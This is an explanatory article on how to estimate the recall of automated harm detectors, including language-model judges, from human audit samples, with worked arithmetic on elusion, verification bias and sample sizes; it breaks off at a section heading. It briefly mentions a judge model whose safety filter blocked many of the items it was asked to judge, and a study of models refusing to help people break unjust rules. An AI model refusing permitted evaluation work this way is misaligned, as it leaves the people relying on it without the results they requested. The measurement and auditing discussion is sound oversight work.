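# Estimating how much rare harm a detector misses: the design of human audit samples

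## Why is recall hard to measure when harm is rare?

A recall audit estimates an automated detector's recall, the share of the harmful items in a large collection that the detector has found. The items may be social media posts, conversations with a chatbot or a company's files in a lawsuit, and "harmful" means whatever the detector looks for. Nobody can read the whole collection, so the auditors draw a sample, have people label the items in it, and use the labels to estimate recall for the whole collection. Much of the method comes from e-discovery, the search of electronic records for documents that a party to a lawsuit must hand over.

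The detector may be a keyword filter, a trained classifier or a language model that applies a written policy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes the usual arrangement with a language model as judge, in which an expensive source of truth, such as a human expert, labels a small set of items and the judge cheaply labels a far larger set. Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. In *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, a case counts as flagged when the service recommends an action such as blocking or review by a moderator. If the operator chooses a lower threshold, the detector flags more items and finds more of the harm, but it usually raises more false alarms too.

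### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Comparing the detector's decision with the human verdict puts every item into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a harmful item that the detector flagged, and a false positive (FP) is a benign item that it flagged. A false negative (FN) is a harmful item that it missed, and a true negative (TN) is a benign item that it did not flag. This scheme assumes that every item either is or is not harmful. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) calls this kind of assumption a "convenient fiction" when lawyers apply it to relevance. The arithmetic below relies on the assumption and treats the human verdict as the truth.

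The example throughout is an invented collection of 1,000,000 conversations. The detector flags 10,000 of them, and the rest fall into three bands by score.

| Group | Items | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Unflagged, highest scores | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| Unflagged, middle scores | 170,000 | 680 | 169,320 | 0.4% |
| Unflagged, lowest scores | 800,000 | 320 | 799,680 | 0.04% |
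| All unflagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 988,000 | 0.2% |
| Whole collection | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 992,000 | 0.8% |

The auditor knows only the "Items" column, which comes directly from the detector's logs. They don't know how many conversations are harmful or benign, and run the audit to estimate those counts.

Four rates follow from these counts:

| Rate | Question | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
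| Recall | What share of the harm did the detector flag? | TP / (TP + FN) | 6,000 / 8,000 = 75% |
| Precision | What share of the flagged items is harmful? | TP / (TP + FP) | 6,000 / 10,000 = 60% |
| Prevalence | What share of all items is harmful? | (TP + FN) / all items | 8,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.8% |
| Elusion | What share of the unflagged items is harmful? | FN / (FN + TN) | 2,000 / 990,000 = 0.2% |

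People easily confuse elusion, a term from e-discovery, with the share of harm that the detector missed. In the example, the missed share is 25%, over a hundred times the elusion, because its denominator is the 8,000 harmful conversations rather than the 990,000 unflagged ones. The name "false negative rate" adds to the confusion because it normally means FN / (FN + TP), which is one minus recall, but some papers use it for elusion. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports a "false negative rate" of 1.7% after annotators found 6 disclosures about an agent's owner in 361 posts where a language model had found none. This figure is elusion, so it is evidence that few unflagged posts contain a disclosure, but the share of all disclosures that the model missed also depends on how many posts were flagged and how many were not.

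Precision can also mislead, because it changes with prevalence. The example detector flags 75% of harmful conversations and about 0.4% of benign ones. At those rates, its precision would be 99.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but it is 60% in the collection. *SITO* therefore recalculates precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%, and cautions that precision on a balanced set is a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong when harm is rare.

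### High accuracy with low recall

Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classified correctly, or (TP + TN) / all items. For the example detector it is 99.4%. A much worse detector that raised the same 4,000 false alarms but flagged only 2,000 of the 8,000 harmful conversations would have a recall of 25%, yet its accuracy would still be 99.0%. A program that never flags anything would have a recall of zero and an accuracy of 99.2%, which is higher than the second detector's.

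This result comes from the 992,000 benign items, which are nearly all easy to classify and far outnumber the 8,000 harmful ones. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives the same reason for not judging a safety predictor on accuracy alone. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show the effect on real comments. They ran a crude ten-keyword filter over about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which human annotators had labeled 5.9% toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but removed only about a third of the toxic comments.

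Neither recall nor precision includes true negatives in its formula, so a large number of them cannot inflate either measure. However, having many benign items makes recall harder to estimate.

### Precision is cheap to estimate

To estimate precision, the auditor has people label a random sample of flagged conversations, where harm is common. With 385 labels and a true precision of 60%, the estimate will usually be within 5 percentage points of the true value. The labels may already exist. Oard and Webber (2013) note in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* that lawyers sometimes read every document in the retrieved set before handing it over.

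Recall is harder to measure than precision because the auditor has no list of harmful conversations to sample from. With such a list, the auditor could draw a random sample and count how many the detector had flagged. Oard and Webber make the same point about relevant documents in a lawsuit, the counterpart of harmful conversations here. The retrieved set is given, but the relevant set has to be estimated. Some harmful conversations are among the 10,000 flagged ones, where they are easy to find, and the rest are scattered through 990,000 others at a rate of about one in 500.

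Professional judgment is not a good substitute for searching that pile either. Oard and Webber recount a study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers for the defendants in a real case searched their client's documents until they were confident they had found 75% of the relevant ones. The researchers then had the same lawyers judge a sample of the documents the search had not retrieved, and estimated recall at about 20%.

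### What a random sample can tell

Suppose the auditor draws a simple random sample of 10,000 from the 990,000 unflagged conversations, so that every possible set of 10,000 is equally likely to be chosen. Each sampled conversation then represents 99 unflagged ones. On average, the labellers will find about 20 harmful conversations in the sample. Finding 20 gives an estimate of 20 × 99 = 1,980 missed harms, close to the true 2,000.

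Another sample might contain 15 harmful conversations, or 26. An estimator is unbiased if the average of its estimates, over all the samples the auditor could have drawn, equals the true value. The sample rate of harm is an unbiased estimate of elusion, though any single estimate can still be well off. Wei and colleagues tie unbiasedness to representative sampling and human labels, since a classifier's labels would add its own errors to the estimate. An estimate of recall is not exactly unbiased, because it is a ratio of two estimated quantities. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, finds that the bias can be serious when samples are small and harm is very rare.

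The standard error measures how far estimates typically stray from the truth as one sample replaces another. For a rate *p* and a simple random sample of *n* items it is

√( p (1 − p) / n ).

With *p* at 0.2% and *n* at 10,000, this comes to 0.045 percentage points, or about 4.5 finds on an expected 20.

The simplest 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If many auditors drew their own samples and calculated this range, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate, though fewer would if the samples contained only a few harms. A typical sample of 10,000 here gives a range for elusion from 0.11% to 0.29%, which means between about 1,130 and 2,870 missed harms. Even if the auditor knew that the detector had flagged exactly 6,000 harms, recall could lie anywhere from 68% to 84%, so 10,000 labels are not enough to distinguish a detector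 that misses one harm in three from one that misses one in six.

A smaller sample can make recall look perfect, which is worse than giving a wide range. An auditor who labels 385 unflagged conversations has about a 46% chance of finding no harm, and a naive calculation would then put recall at 100%. Webber warns of this false impression and adds that people who evaluate their own system have a perverse incentive to keep the sample small.

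### The cost of a simple random sample

How many labels would be enough? A common target is to estimate the rate *p* to within 20% of itself with 95% confidence, so that a true rate of 1% yields an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. Wei and colleagues use this target. It requires 1.96 standard errors to equal 0.2*p*:

1.96 × √( p (1 − p) / n ) = 0.2 p

Squaring both sides gives 1.96² × p (1 − p) / n = 0.04 p². Solve for *n*, and one factor of *p* cancels:

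n = 1.96² (1 − p) / (0.04 p)

When harm becomes ten times rarer, the number of labels needed grows about tenfold, because *p* remains in the denominator.

| True rate | Labels needed to be within 20% | Labels needed to be within 10% | Harmful items found, on average, at the 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 3,500 | 86 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 38,000 | 95 |
| 0.2% (elusion in the example) | 47,400 | 190,000 | 96 |
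| 0.1% | 96,000 | 384,000 | 96 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 3,840,000 | 96 |

As the last column shows, the 20% target requires finding about 90 to 100 harmful items, whatever the rate of harm. When harm is rarer, people must read more benign items to find that many. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of items they must read.

In the example, 47,400 labels would put the estimate of missed harms between about 1,600 and 2,400. Recall would then lie between 71% and 79%, again assuming that the auditor knows the number of flagged harms. A 20% error in the number of missed harms changes recall by only about 4 points because the 6,000 flagged harms make up most of the total. The studies of legal review that Oard and Webber collect report average speeds of about 15 to 60 documents an hour. At those speeds, labeling 47,400 items would still take between about 800 and 3,200 hours. Conversations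 may take more or less time to review than legal files, but the order of magnitude is unlikely to change.

An auditor might instead sample the whole collection, flagged and unflagged together, and compute recall from the harmful items in the sample, but this saves little labeling. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) calculate that estimating recall within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires a sample containing about 385 relevant documents. At a prevalence of 1%, that means labeling some 38,500 documents, which they call prohibitive in many settings. The figure of 385 assumes a recall of 50%, the worst case. At a recall of 75%, about 288 harmful items are enough, but at the example's prevalence of 0.8%, finding them would still require labeling about 36,000 conversations.

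People in e-discovery also cite 385 as a total sample size that gives a "margin of error" of 5 percentage points, and 2,400 as one that gives 2 points. Those margins apply to a rate across all the sampled items. Grossman and Cormack object that vendors let these be mistaken for margins on recall, where the real error is several times larger. In the example, a random sample of 2,400 from the whole collection contains about 19 harmful conversations, so the margin on recall is roughly 19 percentage points either way.

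Prevalence in practice is often below the example's 0.8%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and around 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, though the company cautions that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity and 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content. If a detector has already caught much of the harm, the rate among the remaining items is even lower.

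### What an audit has to decide

A simple random sample doesn't use the detector's scores. In the example, 81% of the labels would go to the lowest score band, which holds 16% of the missed harm, and only 2% to the highest band, which holds half. The first decision in an audit is therefore which items people should label, and the scores can guide it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which items with a high risk score are more likely to enter the daily sample, but the score doesn't replace the label.

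When conversations have unequal chances of being sampled, the auditor has to decide how to weight their labels. If the sample includes one in 10 conversations from the highest band and one in 400 from the lowest, each harmful conversation sampled from the highest band represents 10 in the collection, and each from the lowest represents 400. An auditor who counted them equally would overestimate how common harm is in the collection, because harmful conversations make up a larger share of the sample.

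Large weights also make the result sensitive to chance. One more harmful case found in the lowest band would add 400 to the estimate of missed harm and lower the example's recall from 75% to 71%. So the auditor must also choose an uncertainty interval for recall itself that remains valid when the estimate rests on only a few harmful cases.

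## Do published accuracy figures show how much harm is missed?

Most published accuracy figures don't show how much harm is missed. The most common error comes from combining two samples in one table without accounting for the very different sizes of the groups they represent. Suppose the auditor of the example collection labels 500 flagged conversations and 500 unflagged ones, and finds 300 harmful conversations among the flagged and one among the unflagged.

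| Group | Labeled | Harmful | Benign | Conversations each label stands for | Estimated harms in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 300 | 200 | 20 | 6,000 |
| Unflagged | 500 | 1 | 499 | 1,980 | 1,980 |

The auditor found 301 harmful conversations, 300 of which the detector had flagged, for a recall of 300 / 301, or 99.7%. But each flagged conversation in the sample stands for 20 in the collection, and each unflagged one for 1,980. With those sampling weights, recall is 6,000 / (6,000 + 1,980), or about 75%.

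Every label in the table is correct. The 99.7% is wrong because a flagged conversation was 99 times as likely to enter the sample as an unflagged one, and the size of the error follows from that ratio:

flagged harms per missed harm, in the raw table = flagged harms per missed harm, in the collection × 99

The collection holds three flagged harms for every missed one. Multiplying by 99 gives 297 to one, or an apparent recall of 99.7%. Good and bad detectors therefore both appear to have recall near 100%. The much worse detector from the previous section has a recall of 25%, but samples of 500 and 500 would contain, on average, about 167 flagged harms and three missed ones. Its recall would appear to be 98% in the raw table.

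The raw table errs in the other direction on false alarms, making the detector look worse than it is. The detector flagged 200 of the 699 benign conversations in the table, or 29%, but it flags only about 0.4% of benign conversations in the collection. The table still gives the correct precision, 300 in 500.

### Verification bias

Researchers in diagnostic medicine call this error verification bias. It arises when the result of the test being studied decides who gets the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. If researchers compute sensitivity (the medical term for recall) only from the men who had biopsies,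 they leave out most of the cancers the test missed.

In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction that is still widely used. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the correction uses the proportion of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients have it, separately for each test result. For the example collection, this means applying the rate of one in 500 to all 990,000 unflagged conversations, which is the same as weighting the labels.

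The error was common in medicine long before audits of language models. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26% had unrecognized verification bias. Other reviews it cites found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of coronary artery disease and in 54% of 112 studies from major journals. These figures aren't directly comparable because only some of the reviews assessed whether the authors had noticed the bias.

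The correction works only if the verified patients resemble the unverified ones with the same test result, and in medicine they often don't. Patients who pass an exercise stress test rarely have their coronary arteries imaged unless something else suggests disease. Those who do are probably sicker than the rest, in which case the correction would overestimate the number of missed cases. An auditor avoids this by drawing the unflagged sample at random. If they instead reviewed 500 unflagged conversations that users had complained about and found 50 harmful, weighting would produce an estimate of 99,000 missed harms, when the true number is 2,000.

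Weighting a random sample removes the bias, but the estimate is still unreliable when the sample contains few missed cases. The full title of the PSA paper states that the corrections are inadequate "when there are few false negatives". In the example, the whole estimate of missed harm depends on one conversation, and finding a second would lower the weighted recall to 60%.

Recent audits of chatbot logs also label mostly flagged messages. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched about 1.5 million user messages for hostility and coercion, using a list of word patterns and a moderation classifier. To estimate precision, they had a language model label several hundred flagged messages. They checked only 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, and four of these were misses (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%).

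Those 29 labels affect the recall estimate more than all the others. The detectors together flagged about 74,000 messages and left about 1.42 million unflagged. If the 29 were a random draw from the unflagged messages, the detectors missed about 196,000 cases. Recall would then be at most about 27%, even if every flagged message were a true case. Across the interval, that upper limit ranges from 15% to 49%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that recall is "materially incomplete".

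### Figures that people mistake for recall

Studies that validate a language-model judge usually compare its verdicts with human labels and report a summary statistic. Several common statistics resemble recall but can look good even when the judge misses much of the harm. The table compares the example detector with a program that never flags anything.

| Figure | Formula | Example detector | Program that never flags |
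|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% | 0% |
| Agreement with people | (TP + TN) / all items | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.66 | 0 |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Misses as a share of all items | FN / all items | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Agreement is another name for accuracy, which the previous section covered. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of "harmful" verdicts. In the example, chance alone would produce 98.2% agreement, so the observed 99.4% gives a kappa of only 0.66. The program that never flags would have a kappa of 0. But kappa counts missed harms and false alarms equally. A detector that flagged 6,400 conversations, 4,800 of them harmful, would also have a kappa of 0.66, but its recall would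 be 60% rather than 75%.

Averages over both classes have a similar weakness. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) asked four language models to judge whether answers to questions about human rights were aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and compared their verdicts with expert labels. One judge, Fanar, had a weighted F1 score of 0.82 when its prompt named the main human-rights principles. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and the weighted version averages the two classes' scores in proportion to class size. Fanar's F1 was 0.91 on the aligned answers, which made up four fifths of those it judged, and 0.40 on the misaligned ones. It caught only 110 of 428 misaligned answers, a recall of 25.7%.

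Even that figure leaves out the answers on which Fanar returned no verdict. Its safety filter blocked many requests, most often those containing misaligned answers, so Fanar judged only 428 of the 1,098 answers that the other judges received. If an operator let the blocked answers through as unflagged, recall would fall to 10%. If the operator sent them all to a human reviewer, recall would rise to 71%, but there would be several hundred more false alarms. Reporting recall for a language-model judge therefore requires a rule for counting items on which the judge returns no verdict.

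Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged items that are benign, or one minus elusion. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports it for a judge that classified how language models respond to people who want help breaking unjust rules. One label recorded whether a refusal cited a harm separate from the rule-breaking. Two reviewers checked 200 classified responses. Their agreement with the judge on this label was moderate, with kappas of 0.557 and 0.495, yet the negative predictive value was 100%.

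A negative predictive value of exactly 100% means that the judge missed none of the cases in the reviewers' consensus. Recall in that sample was therefore also 100%, and the disagreement came from false alarms. Pattison and colleagues mainly needed to know whether they could trust the judge's negative verdicts, which this figure measures directly. The figure is misleading when harm is rare and the value is slightly below 100%, as with the example detector's 99.8%.

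Dividing the misses by the whole sample makes them look even rarer. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make speech-capable language models refuse harmful requests, and used another language model to judge whether the responses were unsafe. Annotators labeled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| Human verdict | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 271 | 43 |
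| Unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The paper gives the false negative rate as "3/500", or 0.6%. But the judge could miss only the 186 unsafe responses, so its miss rate was 3/186, or 1.6%, and its recall was 98.4%. Dividing by the whole sample multiplies the miss rate by the prevalence of unsafe responses. This makes little practical difference here, because 37% of the sample was unsafe and the reported rate was 2.7 times too small. In the example collection, the same division would make the rate 125 times too small, turning a miss rate of 25% into 0.2%.

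Lin and colleagues also note that false alarms outnumbered misses by about 14 to one, and infer that the judge overestimates risk. That is a fair inference about the total, since the judge counted 226 unsafe responses and the annotators counted 186. But a high total doesn't guarantee high recall. The example detector flags 10,000 conversations when only 8,000 are harmful, and still misses 2,000 of the harmful ones.

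### Why recall on a test set may not hold in live traffic

If people label every item in a test set, verification bias can't arise, and recall can be calculated directly from the labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) uses such a test set to evaluate judges that decide whether a language model has complied with a harmful request. The set contains 596 model responses from HarmBench, a public benchmark of such requests, and three people labeled each response. By majority vote, about 270 (45%) were harmful.

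| Judge | Type | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Trained for this task | 0.974 | 0.835 | 0.901 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | General model with a prompt | 0.648 | 0.810 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General model with a prompt | 0.174 | 0.940 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | General model with a prompt | 0.059 | 0.889 | 0.571 |

These judges have similar precision, but their recall ranges from 6% to 97%. Researchers who used Qwen2.5-7B to score attacks on a chatbot would have counted about 50 successes where people counted 270. Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision to remove false alarms, but notes that this does not correct for harm the judge missed. Correcting for that too would require dividing by recall.

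The low figures don't show that language models in general make poor judges. Gao used small, freely available models with a single short, untuned prompt, and left larger commercial models for later work. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, because its developers had built the test set to validate it. In Raad and colleagues' tests, the three judges other than Fanar had recalls between 75% and 90%.

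Low prevalence by itself would not change the classifier's recall of 97%, even in a collection where only 0.8% of items are harmful, because recall is calculated only from harmful items.

What can change recall is the mix of harms. Imagine that the example collection contains 6,000 obvious harms, of which the detector flags 90%, and 2,000 subtle ones, of which it flags 30%. It then finds 5,400 + 600 = 6,000 of the 8,000, the familiar 75%. Now test the same detector on a set in which 95% of the harms are obvious:

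0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%

On a test set with equal numbers of obvious and subtle harms, its recall would be 60%. A harm-rich test set can overstate or understate recall, depending on how its makers found the harmful items. If they collected items that an earlier detector had flagged, obvious cases would dominate. Raad and colleagues instead wrote questions that challenge human rights more directly than everyday prompts do, and they warn against reading the results as rates for ordinary use.

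Test sets also tend to leave out doubtful cases. Raad and colleagues excluded answers that the experts had labeled "partially aligned" from the main comparison, then tested the judges on 711 of them separately. GPT-4o-mini flagged 90% of the clearly misaligned answers as misaligned, but only 62% of the partially aligned ones. If a policy treated both kinds as violations, GPT-4o-mini's recall would be about 79%.

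Prevalence and the mix of harms often change together, which may be why people think low prevalence itself lowers recall. Suppose the operator adds a filter that blocks 90% of the obvious harms before they reach the detector, leaving 600 obvious harms and 2,000 subtle ones. The detector flags 540 of the obvious harms and 600 of the subtle ones, so its recall drops from 75% to 44%, even though the detector itself has not changed.

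When harm is rare, false alarms can also force the operator to choose a different threshold. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the benign responses in Gao's test. At that rate it would raise some 158,000 false alarms in the example collection, and fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to recognize as benign than replies to harmful requests, so the actual number of false alarms should be lower. If there were still too many for the reviewers to handle, the operator would have to raise the threshold, and the recall measured at the old threshold would no longer apply.

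### What platforms have to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Its Article 15(1)(e) requires online platforms that moderate content automatically to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means". The article doesn't fix a formula, a test set or a source of truth. Wei and colleagues warn that platforms could therefore choose whichever measure flatters them. An operator of the example detector could truthfully report any of these as an error rate:

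| What the operator divides | "Error rate" |
|---|---|
| All wrong decisions by all conversations | 0.6% |
| Flags overturned on appeal by all flags, if 400 appeals succeed | 4% |
| Missed harms by all harms | 25% |
| False alarms by all flags | 40% |

Counting successful appeals takes little effort because users do the checking, but it can't reveal missed harm, since nobody appeals against a decision to leave their own post alone. It also undercounts false alarms, because many people never appeal.

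Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret "accuracy" as precision and recall together. They draw partly on the EU's AI Act, which also requires accuracy without defining it. A footnote in the expert guidelines behind that act says that accuracy may not be the most appropriate measure, and that false positives and false negatives may also serve. The paper also connects these errors to rights in the EU's Charter. A false positive interferes with freedom of expression, a false negative leaves discriminatory content in place, and the cost of measuring either affects the freedom to conduct a business. The footnote comes from guidelines behind another law, so it is a weak basis for a duty to report recall. The argument from rights is stronger because it shows why the public needs both figures and why one overall score would hide whether a platform removes too much or too little.

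The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since made the report format uniform. Platforms must use its templates from July 2025, and the quantitative template has a section for automated moderation and indicators of accuracy. Very large platforms, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, report every six months. Their first reports under the templates cover July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. Most other providers report once a year, and their first full year under the templates is 2026. If a provider changes how it calculates a figure, it may publish a revised report, but it must mark the new version and keep the old ones public for at least five years. The uniform format makes reports easier to compare, but readers still need to know which numerator and denominator each platform used.

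Some companies also publish prevalence, which is closer to what a recall audit needs. In 2024, Wei and colleagues knew of only three platforms that did so: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. OpenAI's estimates for sensitive ChatGPT conversations are also prevalence figures. Wei and colleagues show how to calculate recall from prevalence. They divide the number of violations the platform acted on by the total number of violations, which is prevalence times the number of posts. In the example, this is 6,000 / (0.8% × 1,000,000), or 75%. Wei and colleagues suspect that large companies already make this calculation internally.

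An outsider who estimated recall from published figures could get it badly wrong. Takedown counts include mistakes, and dividing all 10,000 flags by the 8,000 harms would give a recall of 125%. Prevalence figures may also leave out the harm that the detector caught. Meta, as quoted by Wei and colleagues, samples content "seen on Facebook", so a post that the company removed before anyone saw it can't enter the sample. If the operator in the example blocked every flagged conversation at once, a sample of the remaining conversations would show a prevalence of 0.2%. This is the elusion rate, and using it as the prevalence for the whole collection would give a recall of 300%.

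The right calculation divides the harm the detector caught by the total of caught and missed harm, or 6,000 / (6,000 + 0.2% × 990,000), which is again 75%. Caught and missed harm have to be counted in the same unit. A sample of views can't stand in for a count of posts, because a missed post that a million people saw weighs a million times as much in the sample as one that a single person saw. To let outsiders calculate recall, a platform would have to publish the number of items it flagged, their precision, the number it left unflagged and the elusion among those, all for the same period.

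## What can a sample of items marked benign show?

A random sample of unflagged items shows roughly how many harmful items the detector missed. Recall also depends on how many it caught, so a detector with high recall and one with low recall can produce the same sample result. People in e-discovery call this sample an elusion test, and they have argued for more than a decade about how much it proves.

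The test is part of technology-assisted review, in which a classifier learns from lawyers' labels to find relevant documents. In the most common form, lawyers label some documents, the classifier ranks the rest, and the lawyers read and label the highest-ranked ones next to retrain the classifier. The lawyers stop when the top of the ranking contains hardly any relevant documents, which can leave millions unread. Nobody will hand over the unread documents, so the lawyers draw a random sample of them to check how much relevant material they are missing.

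An older check used a "control set", a random sample of the whole collection. Control sets need many labels when relevant documents are rare. Partly for that reason, elusion tests are supplementing or even replacing them, according to Lilith Bat-Leah's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, written for ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists.

### From a sample to recall

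For the example collection, the auditor would work through these steps:

1. Fix the period and the detector's threshold, and list all 990,000 unflagged conversations.
2. Draw 3,000 of them at random. Each one stands for 330.
3. Have people label the 3,000. Suppose they find 6 harmful conversations.
4. Scale up to the whole pile: 6 × 330 = 1,980 missed harms.
5. Estimate the harms among the flagged conversations, which number 6,000 in the example.
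6. Divide: 6,000 / (6,000 + 1,980) = 75%.

The labels in steps 3 and 5 have to follow the same standard. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, accept a comparison of found and missed documents only if blind reviewers have judged samples of both. If strict moderators count the flagged harms and lenient auditors count the missed ones, the ratio will partly reflect the difference between the two teams.

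The estimate is rough because the sample contained only six harms. The exact 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.07% to 0.44%, or roughly 730 to 4,300 missed harms. At the lower rate, a sample of 3,000 would contain six or more harms only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate it would contain six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Recall is 89% (6,000 / 6,730) if the detector missed 730 harms and 58% (6,000 / 10,300) if it missed 4,300.

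That range is calculated as if 6,000 were an exact count of the flagged harms. If that number is also estimated from a sample, the auditor needs an interval that accounts for the uncertainty from both samples, which a later section covers.

### When the sample contains no harm

Finding no harm in a sample doesn't mean that the detector missed none. If the true elusion rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random unflagged items are all benign is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

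(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) suggests it for elusion samples that contain no relevant documents. With 150 clean labels, elusion is probably below 2%, and with 300 it is probably below 1%.

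To turn the bound into a claim about recall, the auditor needs the number of flagged harms. Call it *F*, the number of unflagged items *U*, and the recall to be shown *R*. Recall is at least *R* if the detector missed no more than F × (1 − R) / R harms. A clean sample shows that it missed no more than 3U / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = 3 × (U / F) × R / (1 − R)

The detector in the example flagged 6,000 harms, so it can have missed at most 1,500 if its recall is at least 80%. That is an elusion rate of 0.15%, and it takes about 2,000 clean labels to support the claim that the rate is no higher. If the detector had flagged only 600 harms, it could have missed at most 150 at the same recall, and the auditor would need about 20,000 clean labels.

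| Claim about recall | Clean labels needed if 6,000 harms were flagged | Clean labels needed if 600 harms were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 500 | 5,000 |
| At least 70% | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| At least 80% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| At least 90% | 4,500 | 45,000 |

Some published bounds are slightly higher than 3 / n. Grossman and Cormack state that a clean sample of 1,600 limits elusion to 0.23%, while the rule of three gives 0.19%. Their figure is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and gives a bound of 3.7 / n. An auditor who would report a two-sided interval for any other result should also use 3.7 here, which raises the number of labels needed from 2,000 to about 2,400.

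Even when a detector has good recall, a sample of the conversations it didn't flag will often contain harm. A detector that flagged 6,000 harmful conversations and missed 667 would have 90% recall, but a random sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations would contain no harm only about a quarter of the time. An acceptance test that required a sample with no harm would therefore reject this detector about three times in four.

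### Why low elusion proves little

A useless detector that flags 10,000 of the example's conversations at random would catch about 80 of the 8,000 harms, a recall of 1%. The other 7,920 or so would be among the 990,000 unflagged conversations, an elusion of 0.8%, so a report that gave only elusion would make the detector look excellent.

The program from the previous section that never flags anything has the same elusion. Grossman and Cormack conclude from such a case that elusion by itself "conveys no useful information". Levine (2014) gives a similar warning in *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery*, a guide for an e-discovery industry group.

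Elusion becomes informative when the auditor compares it with prevalence:

recall = 1 − elusion × (unflagged items / all items) / prevalence

In the example, recall is 1 − 0.2% × 0.99 / 0.8%, or 75%. The random detector's elusion equals the prevalence, so its recall is about 1%. Elusion alone can also mislead when prevalence is high. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of a million documents, 10% of them relevant, in which a review with 5% elusion has a recall of only 55%.

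Bat-Leah's article for ACEDS describes two hypothetical reviews with identical elusion samples. In each review, lawyers have read 50,000 of 150,000 documents. They sample 383 of the 100,000 unread documents, a size their software calculates for a 5% margin of error, and find 5 relevant ones. The 95% range for elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant, is 0.4% to 3%, or 400 to 3,000 missed documents.

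| Relevant documents already found | Missed documents | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 400 to 3,000 | 91% to 99% |
| 4,000 | 400 to 3,000 | 57% to 91% |

The sample is large enough for the first review but probably too small for the second. Bat-Leah therefore starts from the recall that the lawyers want to show. In the second review, recall of at least 75% allows at most 1,333 missed documents, an elusion of 1.33%. She expects elusion of about 0.65%, and calculates that a sample of 1,078 with no more than 7 relevant documents would keep the upper limit on elusion below 1.33%. In her example, the lawyers find 3, which puts recall between 83% and 99%.

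Her method requires far more labels when harm is rarer or the expected recall is close to the target. The auditor in the example would need about 3,800 labels to show a recall of at least 60%, provided the sample contained harm at the true rate of 0.2%. They would need about 30,000 to show at least 70%, because a detector with 75% recall exceeds that target by too little to allow for much sampling error.

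### Direct sampling, eRecall and ei-Recall

E-discovery specialists have proposed several ways to estimate recall, which differ mainly in where the sample comes from and which numbers they take as known.

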